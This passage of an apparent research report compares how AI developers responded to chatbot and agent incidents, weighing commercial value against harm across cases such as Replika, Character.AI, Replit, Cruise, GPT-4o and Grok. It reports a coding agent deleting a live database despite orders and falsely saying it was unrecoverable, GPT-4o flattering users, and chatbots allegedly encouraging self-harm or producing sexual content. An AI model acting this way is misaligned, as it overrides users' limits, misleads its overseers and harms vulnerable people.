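This comparison has two serious weaknesses. The ruling uses "Google AI" for all the company's AI products, including Gemma, so it doesn't show which of the 22 statements came from Gemini. The people complaining also had very different amounts of power. Blackburn had questioned a Google executive about Gemma at a Senate hearing, and she could help write laws that govern the company. Google may have acted faster because a senator complained, regardless of which model was at fault.

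Blackburn reported in her second letter that Gemini didn't invent an accusation when asked the same question about her. She took this as proof that Google knew how to prevent the problem and had chosen not to in Gemma. A single answer is weak evidence, because a language model can respond differently each time. But if she was right, Google had put more work into safeguards for its more valuable model, as the cost model predicts. A flagship with better safeguards needs to be withdrawn less often, so an outsider who looks only at withdrawals would mistake the extra work for leniency.

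### Faults that a company can isolate

Ease of repair fits the developers' responses in most of the seven cases about as well as commercial value does. Bing Chat misbehaved mainly in long sessions and Gemini mainly in pictures of people, while the most alarming reports about Meta's chatbots concerned minors. Each company restricted those uses and left the rest of the product alone. Tay and Galactica could misbehave in almost any answer, and their developers withdrew them. BlenderBot 3 is again the exception, because its offensive replies could also appear anywhere, but Meta left it running.

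However, a fault can seem isolated only because the company has already isolated it. Meta could also have chosen a milder remedy for Galactica by limiting the demo to researchers who applied for access, as it did with Llama three months later. Pineau told VentureBeat that if she were doing it again, Meta "would just manage the release".

Meta may have had too few people on the project to do so then. The Galactica developer whom Willison quotes said the team had eight people, about a tenth of the number on other language models at the time. They were overstretched and released the demo without checks. Companies assign more staff to products they expect to earn money from, so commercial value may lead to milder responses even when no manager weighs revenue against harm. A study that treated ease of repair only as an alternative explanation to commercial value would miss this part of the effect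 of commercial value.

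## Case reports on specialist products and small companies

Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, probably earned about $20 million in 2023 and had little else to sell. Google could drop a feature that earned that much a year with almost no effect on its total revenue. Replika's value was therefore low in absolute revenue but very high as a share of the firm's business, and these two measures predict opposite responses to misbehavior.

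### Why share of the firm could matter

The cost model leaves out the size of the developer, which matters because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a product is worth $50 million, and keeping it on sale brings a 40 per cent chance of $400 million in damages. A developer worth $10 billion would have to pay in full, so continuing leaves it $110 million worse off on average (50 − 0.4 × 400). Economists would call a developer that owns nothing else *judgment-proof*, because it would go bankrupt and pay only what it had. It has a 60 per cent chance of keeping the $50 million product, so continuing is worth $30 million to it on average (0.6 × 50), while permanent withdrawal leaves it with nothing.

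This reasoning applies to giving up the product for good. A start-up can still afford to remove one feature or stop selling for a week, so dependence on one product should lead to partial or brief responses more often than to no response.

The table covers six incidents, with two rows for the Kumma teddy bear because both its maker and its AI supplier acted. Numbers in brackets are steps on the severity scale.

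| Case | Harm | What the acting party had at stake | Most severe response | Who or what forced it | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa (2023) | Potential injury | No revenue | Taken offline (6) | A user's complaint and publicity | No return date given |
| Kumma: OpenAI (2025) | Potential harm to children | One small customer | Customer cut off (4) | A consumer group's report | Apparently, within two weeks |
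| Kumma: FoloToy (2025) | Potential harm to children | Its whole range of toys | Sales stopped (6) | The same report | Yes, after about a week |
| Replika (2023) | Sexual content shown to minors, alleged | A feature behind perhaps half its income | Feature cut off (4) | Disputed | Partly, after seven weeks |
| Character.AI (2025) | Deaths, alleged | Less than a tenth of its users | Main feature cut off for minors (4) | Lawsuits and regulators | Intended to last |
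| Replit (2025) | Data loss | Its main product | Patch (3) | A customer's public posts | No |
| Cruise (2023–24) | Serious injury | All of Cruise, a small part of General Motors | Permanent withdrawal (7) | A state regulator, then the parent company | Briefly and in part |

### Tessa

In March 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, told its helpline volunteers that it would close the helpline and make more use of Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. Researchers had built Tessa with NEDA funding, and their version could give only prewritten answers. Cass, a company that makes mental health chatbots, ran Tessa free of charge. In 2022 Cass added a feature that could compose new answers, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023).

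Sharon Maxwell, who had lived with an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa in May 2023. It advised her to lose one to two pounds a week and to eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. NEDA took Tessa offline "until further notice" on 30 May, less than 24 hours after she sent it screenshots.

The value explanation predicts Tessa's quick withdrawal, because Tessa earned nothing for either organisation. But Tessa was worth no more when it misbehaved earlier, and those incidents led to patches rather than withdrawal. In October 2022, the head of another eating disorder charity sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa urged her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit, and the offending text soon disappeared. Cass's chief executive said his company also fixed a second bad answer early in 2023.

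By the time Maxwell complained, far more people were paying attention. She had posted about Tessa on social media, and NPR had reported the helpline's closure six days before the takedown. The Guardian's *US eating disorder helpline takes down AI chatbot over harmful advice* (2023) reports that NEDA had also fired four helpline employees who had formed a union. Public attention therefore explains why NEDA went from patching Tessa to withdrawing it better than commercial value does. If anything, Tessa had become more important to NEDA, which was about to lose its human helpline.

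Harm may also have played a part, because calorie targets are more dangerous than a tip about fruit to someone with an eating disorder. And crisis communication theory predicts a more severe response to a repeated failure.

NEDA and Cass disagreed about who was responsible. NEDA said it had never approved the new feature, while Cass said the contract covered it. Because NEDA was the deployer, its decision is weak evidence of how Cass would have treated a chatbot that Cass relied on for income.

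### Kumma: a supplier sanctions a small customer

Kumma is a $99 talking teddy bear from FoloToy, a small company in Singapore. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests in which the bear explained sexual fetishes and gave advice on finding knives and lighting matches. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (Harding, 2025) reports that OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models a day later. According to Futurism, FoloToy first said it would withdraw only Kumma, but then stopped selling all its products.

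Both measures appear to have been short. FoloToy announced on 24 November that it was gradually resuming sales after "a full week of rigorous review", according to Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back*. At about the same time, customers choosing a model for the bear could again select OpenAI's, including the new GPT-5.1, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*. Neither company would confirm that OpenAI had lifted the suspension. Reports also conflict about which model the bear was using. Gizmodo found the older GPT-4o named on FoloToy's website, but AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reported that the site named a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The evidence that sales resumed is solid, but OpenAI's reinstatement of FoloToy is only probable.

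Suspending FoloToy cost OpenAI almost nothing. Even if FoloToy had paid it $1 million a year, which is almost certainly a large overestimate, OpenAI would have lost about $2,700 a day. Under the cost model's rule, cutting off the customer would beat a patch once OpenAI expected further misbehaviour to cost it more than about $68,000, and another week of bad press about sexual content in a teddy bear could easily cost a company that much.

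OpenAI did not sanction GPT-4o, the model that had produced the most explicit sexual replies. It stayed available to other customers and in ChatGPT, where it was already the subject of several lawsuits over users' deaths. The advice on knives, pills and matches came from tests with a model made by the French developer Mistral, so OpenAI's suspension could not have prevented it. A count of severe responses that included Kumma would make developers look stricter with their AI systems than they were, because OpenAI stopped supplying one small customer but kept the model in service.

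OpenAI said its rules applied to every developer using its models, but its enforcement seems to have followed publicity. Futurism reported that several teddy bears advertised as using OpenAI's technology were still for sale on Amazon after the suspension. In December PIRG reported that a toy rabbit from the Chinese company Alilo, advertised as using an OpenAI model, would also discuss sexual kinks. OpenAI told Harding that it had no direct relationship with Alilo, had seen no traffic from the company's domain and was investigating. This suggests OpenAI can't always tell which toys use its models and has to rely on outsiders to find those that break its rules.

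This case lacks a comparison with a large customer whose product had the same fault. OpenAI had announced a partnership with Mattel, the maker of Barbie, in June 2025, but no Mattel toy had misbehaved, so it is unknown whether OpenAI would have suspended Mattel within a day.

FoloToy had much more to lose than OpenAI, and it still stopped selling everything it made. This counts against the prediction that dependence on a product makes a company unwilling to act. But the stoppage lasted only about a week and ended just before the peak of the Christmas shopping season. It also did not affect the bears children already had. In PIRG's December tests, Kumma no longer explained kinks or how to light matches, so the repair seems to have worked, at least for the faults PIRG had publicised.

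A year later, retailers were putting pressure on all AI toymakers. In December 2026, Amazon began removing many AI toys from its store and introduced strict checks on new ones, according to Ulanoff (2026) in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*. Amazon, like OpenAI, would lose little revenue by dropping a small toymaker.

### Replika

Replika's users design a companion and talk to it as a friend, mentor or romantic partner. In March 2023 Luka reported two million users, of whom 250,000 paid, according to *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023). At the annual price of $69.99, those subscribers would have brought in about $17.5 million a year. Erotic role-play was a paid feature, and roughly half of all users were in romantic relationships with their companions, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues,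 2024). If the same was true of subscribers, about half of Luka's income depended partly on these relationships.

In early February 2023, Luka removed erotic role-play for everyone. Replikas that had gone along with sexual conversation now answered with lines such as "let's change the subject". Relative to the company's size, this was one of the most expensive restrictions in the six cases, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a company that depends on a product will protect its income first.

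#### Who forced the change

Italy's data protection authority had ordered Luka on 2 February to stop processing Italian users' data, because the app put minors at risk. Until then, people signing up had to give only a name, an email address and a gender, according to Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). Luka faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide revenue if it didn't comply.

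Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's chief executive, told Reuters that neither the Italian order nor investors had anything to do with the removal. She said she wanted to set ethical standards and allow nothing beyond "PG-13 romance". Luka's letter to the regulator on 31 March gives some reason to doubt this, since it listed limits on sexual conversation among the steps the company had taken in connection with the order. But Luka had also blocked the whole app in Italy, which was enough to comply with an order about Italian users. The worldwide removal therefore went further than the regulator had required. Luka may have done this because it feared similar orders elsewhere, or for the reasons Kuyda gave.

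Luka faced other pressures to make the change. Users had complained that Replikas made aggressive sexual advances, and Mozilla Foundation's *Replika* gives those complaints as the reason for the change. An investor told Tong that many leading venture capital firms avoid anything resembling pornography because they fear for their reputations. *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts* (Kahn, 2023) paraphrases Kuyda as saying in July that the change was necessary to make the chatbots safe and "commercially acceptable" to most users. A small company's value depends on future customers and investors as well as current subscribers, so Luka may have judged that the feature was worth less than the respectability it would lose by keeping it.

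#### Why Luka partly reversed it

Losing the feature distressed users. Moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention services. De Freitas and colleagues compared forum posts from before and after the change and found signs of mourning and worse mental health. The loss also seems to have upset users more than an ordinary software update would. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a comparison in which posts about Replika showed more sadness, and more talk of a companion being gone altogether, than posts about OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4 with GPT-5.

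On 24 March, about seven weeks after the removal, Kuyda announced that anyone who had joined before 1 February could switch back to the earlier version. In *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*, Tong quotes her as writing that the only way to make up for the loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". Newer users would not get erotic role-play, and Luka later launched a separate app, Blush, for romantic and sexual relationships.

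This split between old and new users fits two motives equally well, since the old users were both the people the change had hurt and the customers Luka stood to lose. But it is hard to explain as a response to the harm that had prompted the Italian order. Everyone who got the feature back had registered when Replika made no attempt to check ages, although paying by card would have kept some minors out. Luka then described the arrangement to the regulator as a restriction, which was true only for new users.

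A reliable age check would have addressed the harm most directly, but the check remained weak. In April 2025 the regulator found that someone who had registered with a false date of birth could later enter their real age, even one under 18, and keep their access. Anyone the system had turned away could try again in a private browser window with a different email address. The regulator announced a €5 million fine the next month in Garante privacy's *AI*, and Luka appealed.

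The restrictions don't seem to have ruined the company. By July 2023 Luka reported 500,000 paying subscribers, twice the March figure, though both figures come from the company and part of the growth came after the reversal. Developers can overestimate the financial cost of a severe response as well as underestimate the harm.

### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional or user-made characters. Critics tend to blame commercial pressure for carelessness with such products. Public Citizen's *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026) describes large technology companies as "desperate for returns" on their AI spending and accuses them of pushing unsafe companions on the public. But commercial incentives can also favor restraint. Early in 2023 Character.AI removed pornographic content from its app, and soon afterwards it raised more than $200 million at a valuation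 of about $1 billion, according to a source who spoke to Reuters. The company said it had never supported pornographic content.

The harm alleged against Character.AI is far worse than the harm in the Tessa, Kumma or Replika cases. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, who killed himself after months of conversations with one of its chatbots. More families sued over the following year, including the parents of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado who also died by suicide. The company and the families agreed to settle several of these cases in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

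Character.AI's response became more severe in stages. When Garcia sued, it announced warnings and prompts directing users to a suicide helpline. In December 2024 it introduced a separate, more cautious model for teenagers, and in 2025 it began sending parents summaries of their children's use. After these patches, it announced on 29 October 2025, a year after the first lawsuit over a death, that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. It offered them other features instead, such as tools for making videos and stories.

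For a teenager, this removed almost everything that had made the product worth using. The company lost much less, since it estimated that under-18s were less than a tenth of its users. It expected to end 2025 with revenue of about $50 million a year. Teenagers probably brought in less than a tenth of that, because few of them can pay for subscriptions, so cutting them off probably cost the company less than $5 million a year, and a single wrongful-death case could cost more than that.

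It is harder to explain why the company waited a year. It may have waited because it depended on chatbots commercially, but Meta, which depended on advertising, also took nine months from the first press report to cut teenagers off from its AI characters. The two companies acted within three months of each other, when both faced questions from US regulators and legislators about chatbots and children. This outside pressure explains the timing better than how much of each company's revenue came from chatbots.

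### Replit

In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was testing the product in public. He had repeatedly told it not to change anything. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent also produced a false statement that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it.

Within days, Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. He announced that Replit would automatically keep customers' test databases separate from their live ones, make it easier to restore lost data, and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change code. The agent stayed on sale throughout, so the response counts as a patch.

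Replit depended on this agent. Masad had said the month before that the company's annualised revenue had passed $100 million, up from about $10 million at the end of 2024, and the agent had driven most of that growth. But the mild response is only weak evidence that commercial value makes developers more lenient. The harm fell on one customer and was largely reversible, and separating the databases dealt directly with the cause, so a company with no financial interest in the agent might well have done the same.

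### Cruise

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, seriously injuring her.

Cruise kept its taxis running for more than three weeks after the incident. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its permits for driverless cars, saying the vehicles were unsafe and the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations throughout the United States. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a report that left out the dragging, and it paid a $500,000 criminal fine. Cruise's response therefore began near the bottom of the severity scale and ended at the top.

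When Cruise halted operations nationally, it had just lost permission to operate in its most important market, and regulators elsewhere were likely to ask questions. The halt went further than a regulator had asked, but it may not have been entirely voluntary. In November Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. It returned to the road in several cities in 2024 with safety drivers, but in December GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business.

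Cruise is a less clear case of a company giving up a valuable AI system than GM's spending of more than $10 billion suggests. Past spending is a poor measure of value because GM couldn't recover it by carrying on. Cruise earned little from fares and lost billions of dollars. In the cost model, a product that loses money every day is cheaper to withdraw than to keep, even if it would cause no further harm.

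Cruise's value lay in its expected revenue. In 2021 GM suggested that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, more than a quarter of GM's 2023 revenue. By December 2024 GM no longer expected this. It said it was stopping because of the cost of expansion and growing competition, and it expected to save more than $1 billion a year. The accident contributed indirectly, because it led Cruise to lose its permits, many of its senior staff and a year in which competitors carried on.

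The two withdrawals therefore have different explanations. A regulator imposed the first while GM still had high hopes for Cruise. GM chose the second after those hopes had faded, as the value explanation predicts. Treating them as one severe response to one injury would hide that GM kept funding Cruise for 14 months after the accident.

### Softened or delayed?

These cases suggest that dependence on one product does not consistently delay a company's response. FoloToy and Replit acted within days, and Luka removed erotic role-play within about a week of the Italian order. Character.AI took a year and Cruise more than three weeks, but these two cases also involved the most serious harm and the most legal exposure. A company facing a lawsuit over a death may hesitate to do anything that looks like an admission of fault, as Coombs's theory suggests, however many products it has.

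There is better evidence that depending on a product commercially made responses shorter or narrower. Only NEDA, which earned nothing from Tessa, and GM, which had a car business to fall back on, withdrew a product without setting a date for its return. FoloToy stopped all its sales, but only for about a week. After seven weeks, Luka restored the feature it had taken from existing customers, whereas Google, which could easily do without Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people, left it switched off for six months. This is roughly what we would expect from the bankruptcy example.

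Character.AI is the exception, because it depended on chatbots and still made a cut it intended to be permanent. The cut affected less than a tenth of its users, while Luka's removal of erotic role-play affected a feature that brought in perhaps half of the company's income. How severely a company responds therefore seems to depend on how much of its business it would lose by responding, which can be small even when the product is nearly the whole business.

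These cases probably understate how often small companies permanently withdraw a product. A start-up that gives up its only product usually closes, and the public may remember the closure as an ordinary business failure. Embodied, which sold an $800 companion robot for children called Moxie, closed in 2024 because it ran out of money. Nothing suggests that Moxie had misbehaved, but a company that closed after withdrawing a dangerous robot could leave much the same public record.

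## Case reports on released flagship models

Many people would notice if OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT, which more than 900 million people were using every week by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have never permanently withdrawn their main chatbots because of misbehaviour. They have been more willing to remove versions and features, though OpenAI once restored a model within days of removing it because customers objected.

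### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024, and it was the default model for most users. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update that made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

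OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and several other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it released the model.

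OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and watched the reaction over the weekend. It changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday night. On Monday it began rolling everyone back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This was a quick and fairly severe response for a product with 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, especially as most of the harm was still potential. The simplest explanation based on commercial value doesn't predict it, but the cost model does, because OpenAI had a substitute ready. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, and its customers had been using the previous version until that week. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $10 billion in June 2025, or $27 million a day. For a product of that size, the model predicts a rollback rather than a patch once further misbehaviour would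 cost about $8 million, and withdrawal only above about $5.4 billion.

Public attention probably also influenced OpenAI's response, since screenshots of the model's absurd praise had spread widely online. Customer preference alone doesn't explain the response, because users in OpenAI's own test had liked the flattering version.

The previous version may also have had serious faults. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update. His parents later sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to his death. If it did, the fault existed before the update, and the rollback may not have removed it.

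### Customers bring GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without notice, though developers could still use them through OpenAI's programming interface. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, explains that OpenAI wanted to replace a confusing menu of models with a system that chose one automatically. The removal therefore doesn't count as a response to misbehaviour, but OpenAI later reversed it, which shows how customers can make a model harder to remove.

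Many users were unhappy, and some announced that they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan. By 12 August all paying users had it again. Altman wrote that suddenly removing models people depended on "was a mistake", according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. VentureBeat reported that he also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

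OpenAI plausibly had a commercial motive, since only paying customers got the model back. But cancelled subscriptions alone can't have threatened the company much. If 100,000 Plus subscribers had left for good, it would have lost $24 million a year, or about 0.25 per cent of its revenue. OpenAI was probably more worried about damage to the launch of GPT-5. It may also have limited access to paying customers because keeping old models running uses computing capacity.

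Days before the launch, OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Later that month, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reported that GPT-5 gave over 25 per cent fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. By its own account, OpenAI had restored a model that responded to people in distress less well than GPT-5 did.

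Altman thought that "way under" 1 per cent of users had an unhealthy relationship with ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025). The chatbot had about 700 million weekly users at the time, so even a tenth of 1 per cent would have been 700,000 people.

Removing the model could also hurt people. Willison cites Casey Fiesler, a professor, who pointed out that a chatbot should be more careful with personal advice, but that someone already relying on it could suffer from losing it without warning. Luka faced the same problem with Replika and also gave existing customers their old version back. The risk of harm is a good reason to give users notice and help them through the change, but a weaker reason to keep the model indefinitely.

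The episode also shows that a developer's ability to replace a model depends on what its customers want as well as on what its engineers have built. OpenAI had a newer model that it considered better in almost every way, but some customers wouldn't accept it as a replacement. In April, by contrast, the substitute was a version they already knew.

### GPT-4o's retirement

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had earlier restored the model because some subscribers preferred its warmth and needed more time to move creative work to GPT-5. According to OpenAI, newer models now offered more of what those users wanted, and only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI gave no safety reason for the removal, although several lawsuits already concerned the model.

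The 0.1 per cent figure probably understates GPT-4o's popularity among the people who could choose it, since most ChatGPT users don't pay. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users attached to the model started building their own versions. OpenAI kept offering the model to developers.

GPT-4o's retirement is weak evidence of a severe response, even though the model never returned to ChatGPT, because OpenAI regularly retires old models. GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives 11 March 2026 as the date it left ChatGPT. GPT-5.1 lasted about four months, compared with 21 for GPT-4o.

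OpenAI also had evidence that might have justified acting sooner. In October 2025 it reported that GPT-5 gave 39 to 52 per cent fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o in sensitive conversations, according to The Decoder, but it kept offering GPT-4o to paying users for more than three months afterwards. This sequence fits the value explanation fairly well, since OpenAI restored the model when paying customers demanded it and retired it when few people still used it.

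### ChatGPT and alleged deaths

On 26 August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their son Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had isolated him from his family and become his suicide coach, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). It was the first case of its kind against the company. In November seven more lawsuits accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o without adequate safety measures, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. OpenAI faced dozens of private suits by October 2026, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

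Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused the company of having "chosen profit over public safety", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). Later that month, a coalition of state attorneys general was investigating the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

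Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Prosecutors described this as a reckless pursuit of profit, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). The attorneys general are in effect arguing for the value explanation, but they are not neutral because they are suing OpenAI.

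#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI responded with a long series of patches. It announced some of them in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* and in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026).

| Period | Legal pressure | Changes to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | The Raine family sues | Reminders to take breaks; plans for parental controls and better crisis support |
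| September 2025 | The Raine case continues | Parental controls; plans to send sensitive conversations to models that reason before answering |
| October–November 2025 | Seven more suits | An updated model that handles distress better |
| January–February 2026 | A California court coordinates the cases | Software that predicts whether a user is under 18; plans to let adults name a trusted contact |
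| May–June 2026 | Florida sues; other states investigate | Better recognition of risk that builds up over time |
| August–October 2026 | Eight more states sue | ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls |

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might first direct someone to a helpline but, after many messages, give an answer its training should have prevented. Microsoft had found a much less dangerous fault in Bing's long conversations and limited them to five exchanges. OpenAI left long conversations available and relied on better training and reminders to take a break. A strict limit would have been more expensive for OpenAI, because people use ChatGPT for extended work. It could also have cut someone off during a crisis.

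The patches seem to have helped. The Decoder reports that the share of suitable responses in OpenAI's tests on suicide rose from 77 to 91 per cent after the October 2025 update. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for these tests, so the remaining 9 per cent is not the failure rate in ordinary use.

Most of these measures count as patches. The restrictions for minors could count as cutting off a feature for one group, but teenagers kept access to the chatbot. Character.AI, which faced similar allegations, ended open-ended chat for minors.

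#### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI denied in court that it was responsible for Adam Raine's death. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it attributed the harm at least partly to his misuse of ChatGPT and noted that its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI argued that the family had quoted selectively from his conversations.

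The family's lawyer replied that ChatGPT had discouraged Adam from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI had no explanation for his final hours. Both accounts could be accurate, since OpenAI had said in August that ChatGPT usually directs people to help but sometimes fails to after a long exchange.

OpenAI's opponents have also used its openness about faults against it. According to PPC Land, Florida's complaint quotes the company's April 2025 admission that GPT-4o had become too supportive. Developers therefore have some reason to fear that withdrawing a model would look like an admission of fault.

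#### The case against withdrawing ChatGPT

The strongest argument for keeping ChatGPT on sale is that withdrawal would hurt the many people who benefit from it. OpenAI points to uses such as learning new skills and dealing with complicated healthcare systems. Some people in distress would lose a system that often directs them to help, and others would move to chatbots with weaker safeguards.

The number of users also makes the harm difficult to measure. The worldwide suicide rate is about nine deaths per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 81,000 of 900 million ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. We therefore can't determine from the number of lawsuits whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the overall risk. The conversations are better evidence of what happened in a particular case.

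But the benefits to most users are no reason to reject narrower restrictions. OpenAI could have let GPT-4o's removal stand in August 2025, with a period of notice, or barred minors from open-ended chat. Either measure would have let most of the 900 million users keep the product they were using.

The states aren't reported to be asking for ChatGPT's withdrawal either. Xinhua reports that the eight states want changes to how ChatGPT operates, stronger protections, penalties and damages. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models until developers can show that they are aligned with human values. Florida wants limits on collecting data from children under 13, among other changes. Even officials who accuse OpenAI of putting profit first are mostly asking for fixes, so commercial interests alone can't explain why OpenAI's response was mild.

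Financial penalties may not change OpenAI's calculation much. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* compares the suits to an earlier consumer protection campaign that won $942 million from Meta, an amount OpenAI now earns in about a week. That is also well below the roughly $3.4 billion at which taking everything offline for ten days becomes worthwhile in the cost model, and penalties for past conduct don't count towards that threshold.

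ChatGPT is the hardest case for the harm explanation, because OpenAI kept selling it despite allegations that it contributed to deaths, the gravest harm anyone has alleged against a chatbot. The explanation could still hold if developers respond only to harm they accept as proven, since OpenAI disputes its responsibility. But it would then be nearly impossible to test, because a developer with a lot to lose also has more reason to dispute the harm.

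### Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People can use it in a separate app or by tagging its account on the social network X. xAI's purchase of X in March 2025 valued xAI at $80 billion, far more than its sales could justify, so most of Grok's value came from expected revenue.

#### Antisemitic posts in July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok's account praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped the account from replying in text, while the app remained available. Four days later the company apologised and said that a change to the code surrounding the model, live for 16 hours, had led Grok to echo extremist posts by X users. A Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's content, and Poland's digital affairs minister said he would report the matter to the European Commission.

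xAI launched its next flagship model, Grok 4, on 9 July, the day after the worst posts. Microsoft had permanently withdrawn Tay for similar abuse, whereas xAI cut off one feature briefly. The value explanation predicts this difference. So does ease of repair, because xAI could identify a recent change and reverse it, which Microsoft could not do with Tay.

#### Sexualised images in January 2026

The second incident was much more harmful. From late December 2025, X users asked Grok to undress or sexualise real people, including children, in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. When Reuters asked for comment, xAI sent the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies".

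On 9 January 2026 xAI limited image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers, though others could still create images in the app. On 14 January X announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they were illegal.

By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, on 10 and 11 January, and the British communications regulator, Ofcom, had opened an investigation into X on 12 January. California's attorney general announced an investigation on the same day as the broader restrictions, and the European Commission opened its own on 26 January.

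The first restriction applied only to non-paying users. X argued that requiring payment made abusers easier to hold accountable, which is reasonable, since subscribers usually provide a name and card details. But it did little to protect victims from subscribers willing to break the rules. The British government complained that xAI had turned creating unlawful images into a premium service. Five days later, xAI extended the restriction to paying customers, probably because of regulatory pressure.

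Google had been much stricter with Gemini, switching off its ability to generate images of people for six months over a far less serious fault. Both companies had valuable chatbots with an image feature they could remove without withdrawing the chatbot, so the difference in their responses probably reflects how cautious each company was more than commercial value.

### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 as its flagship in February 2026. By November the company was recommending newer models, according to Dubach (2026), but Opus 4.6 was still available. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 5 February 2027 as the earliest date the company might retire the model.

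When testers can make a model produce content that its developer has banned, the model's continued availability is weak evidence that the developer was lenient. Anthropic could add filters to Opus 4.6 or ban abusive users while continuing to list the model as active, so the listing shows only that Anthropic hasn't withdrawn it. Content that a model produces in a test also counts only as potential harm.

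Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and it promises at least 60 days' notice. It gave exactly 60 days when it announced Opus 4.5's retirement on 23 November 2026. Suddenly withdrawing Opus 4.6 would break this promise to customers who had built software on it. Developers can therefore have contractual or reputational reasons to keep an ageing model even after its revenue has fallen.

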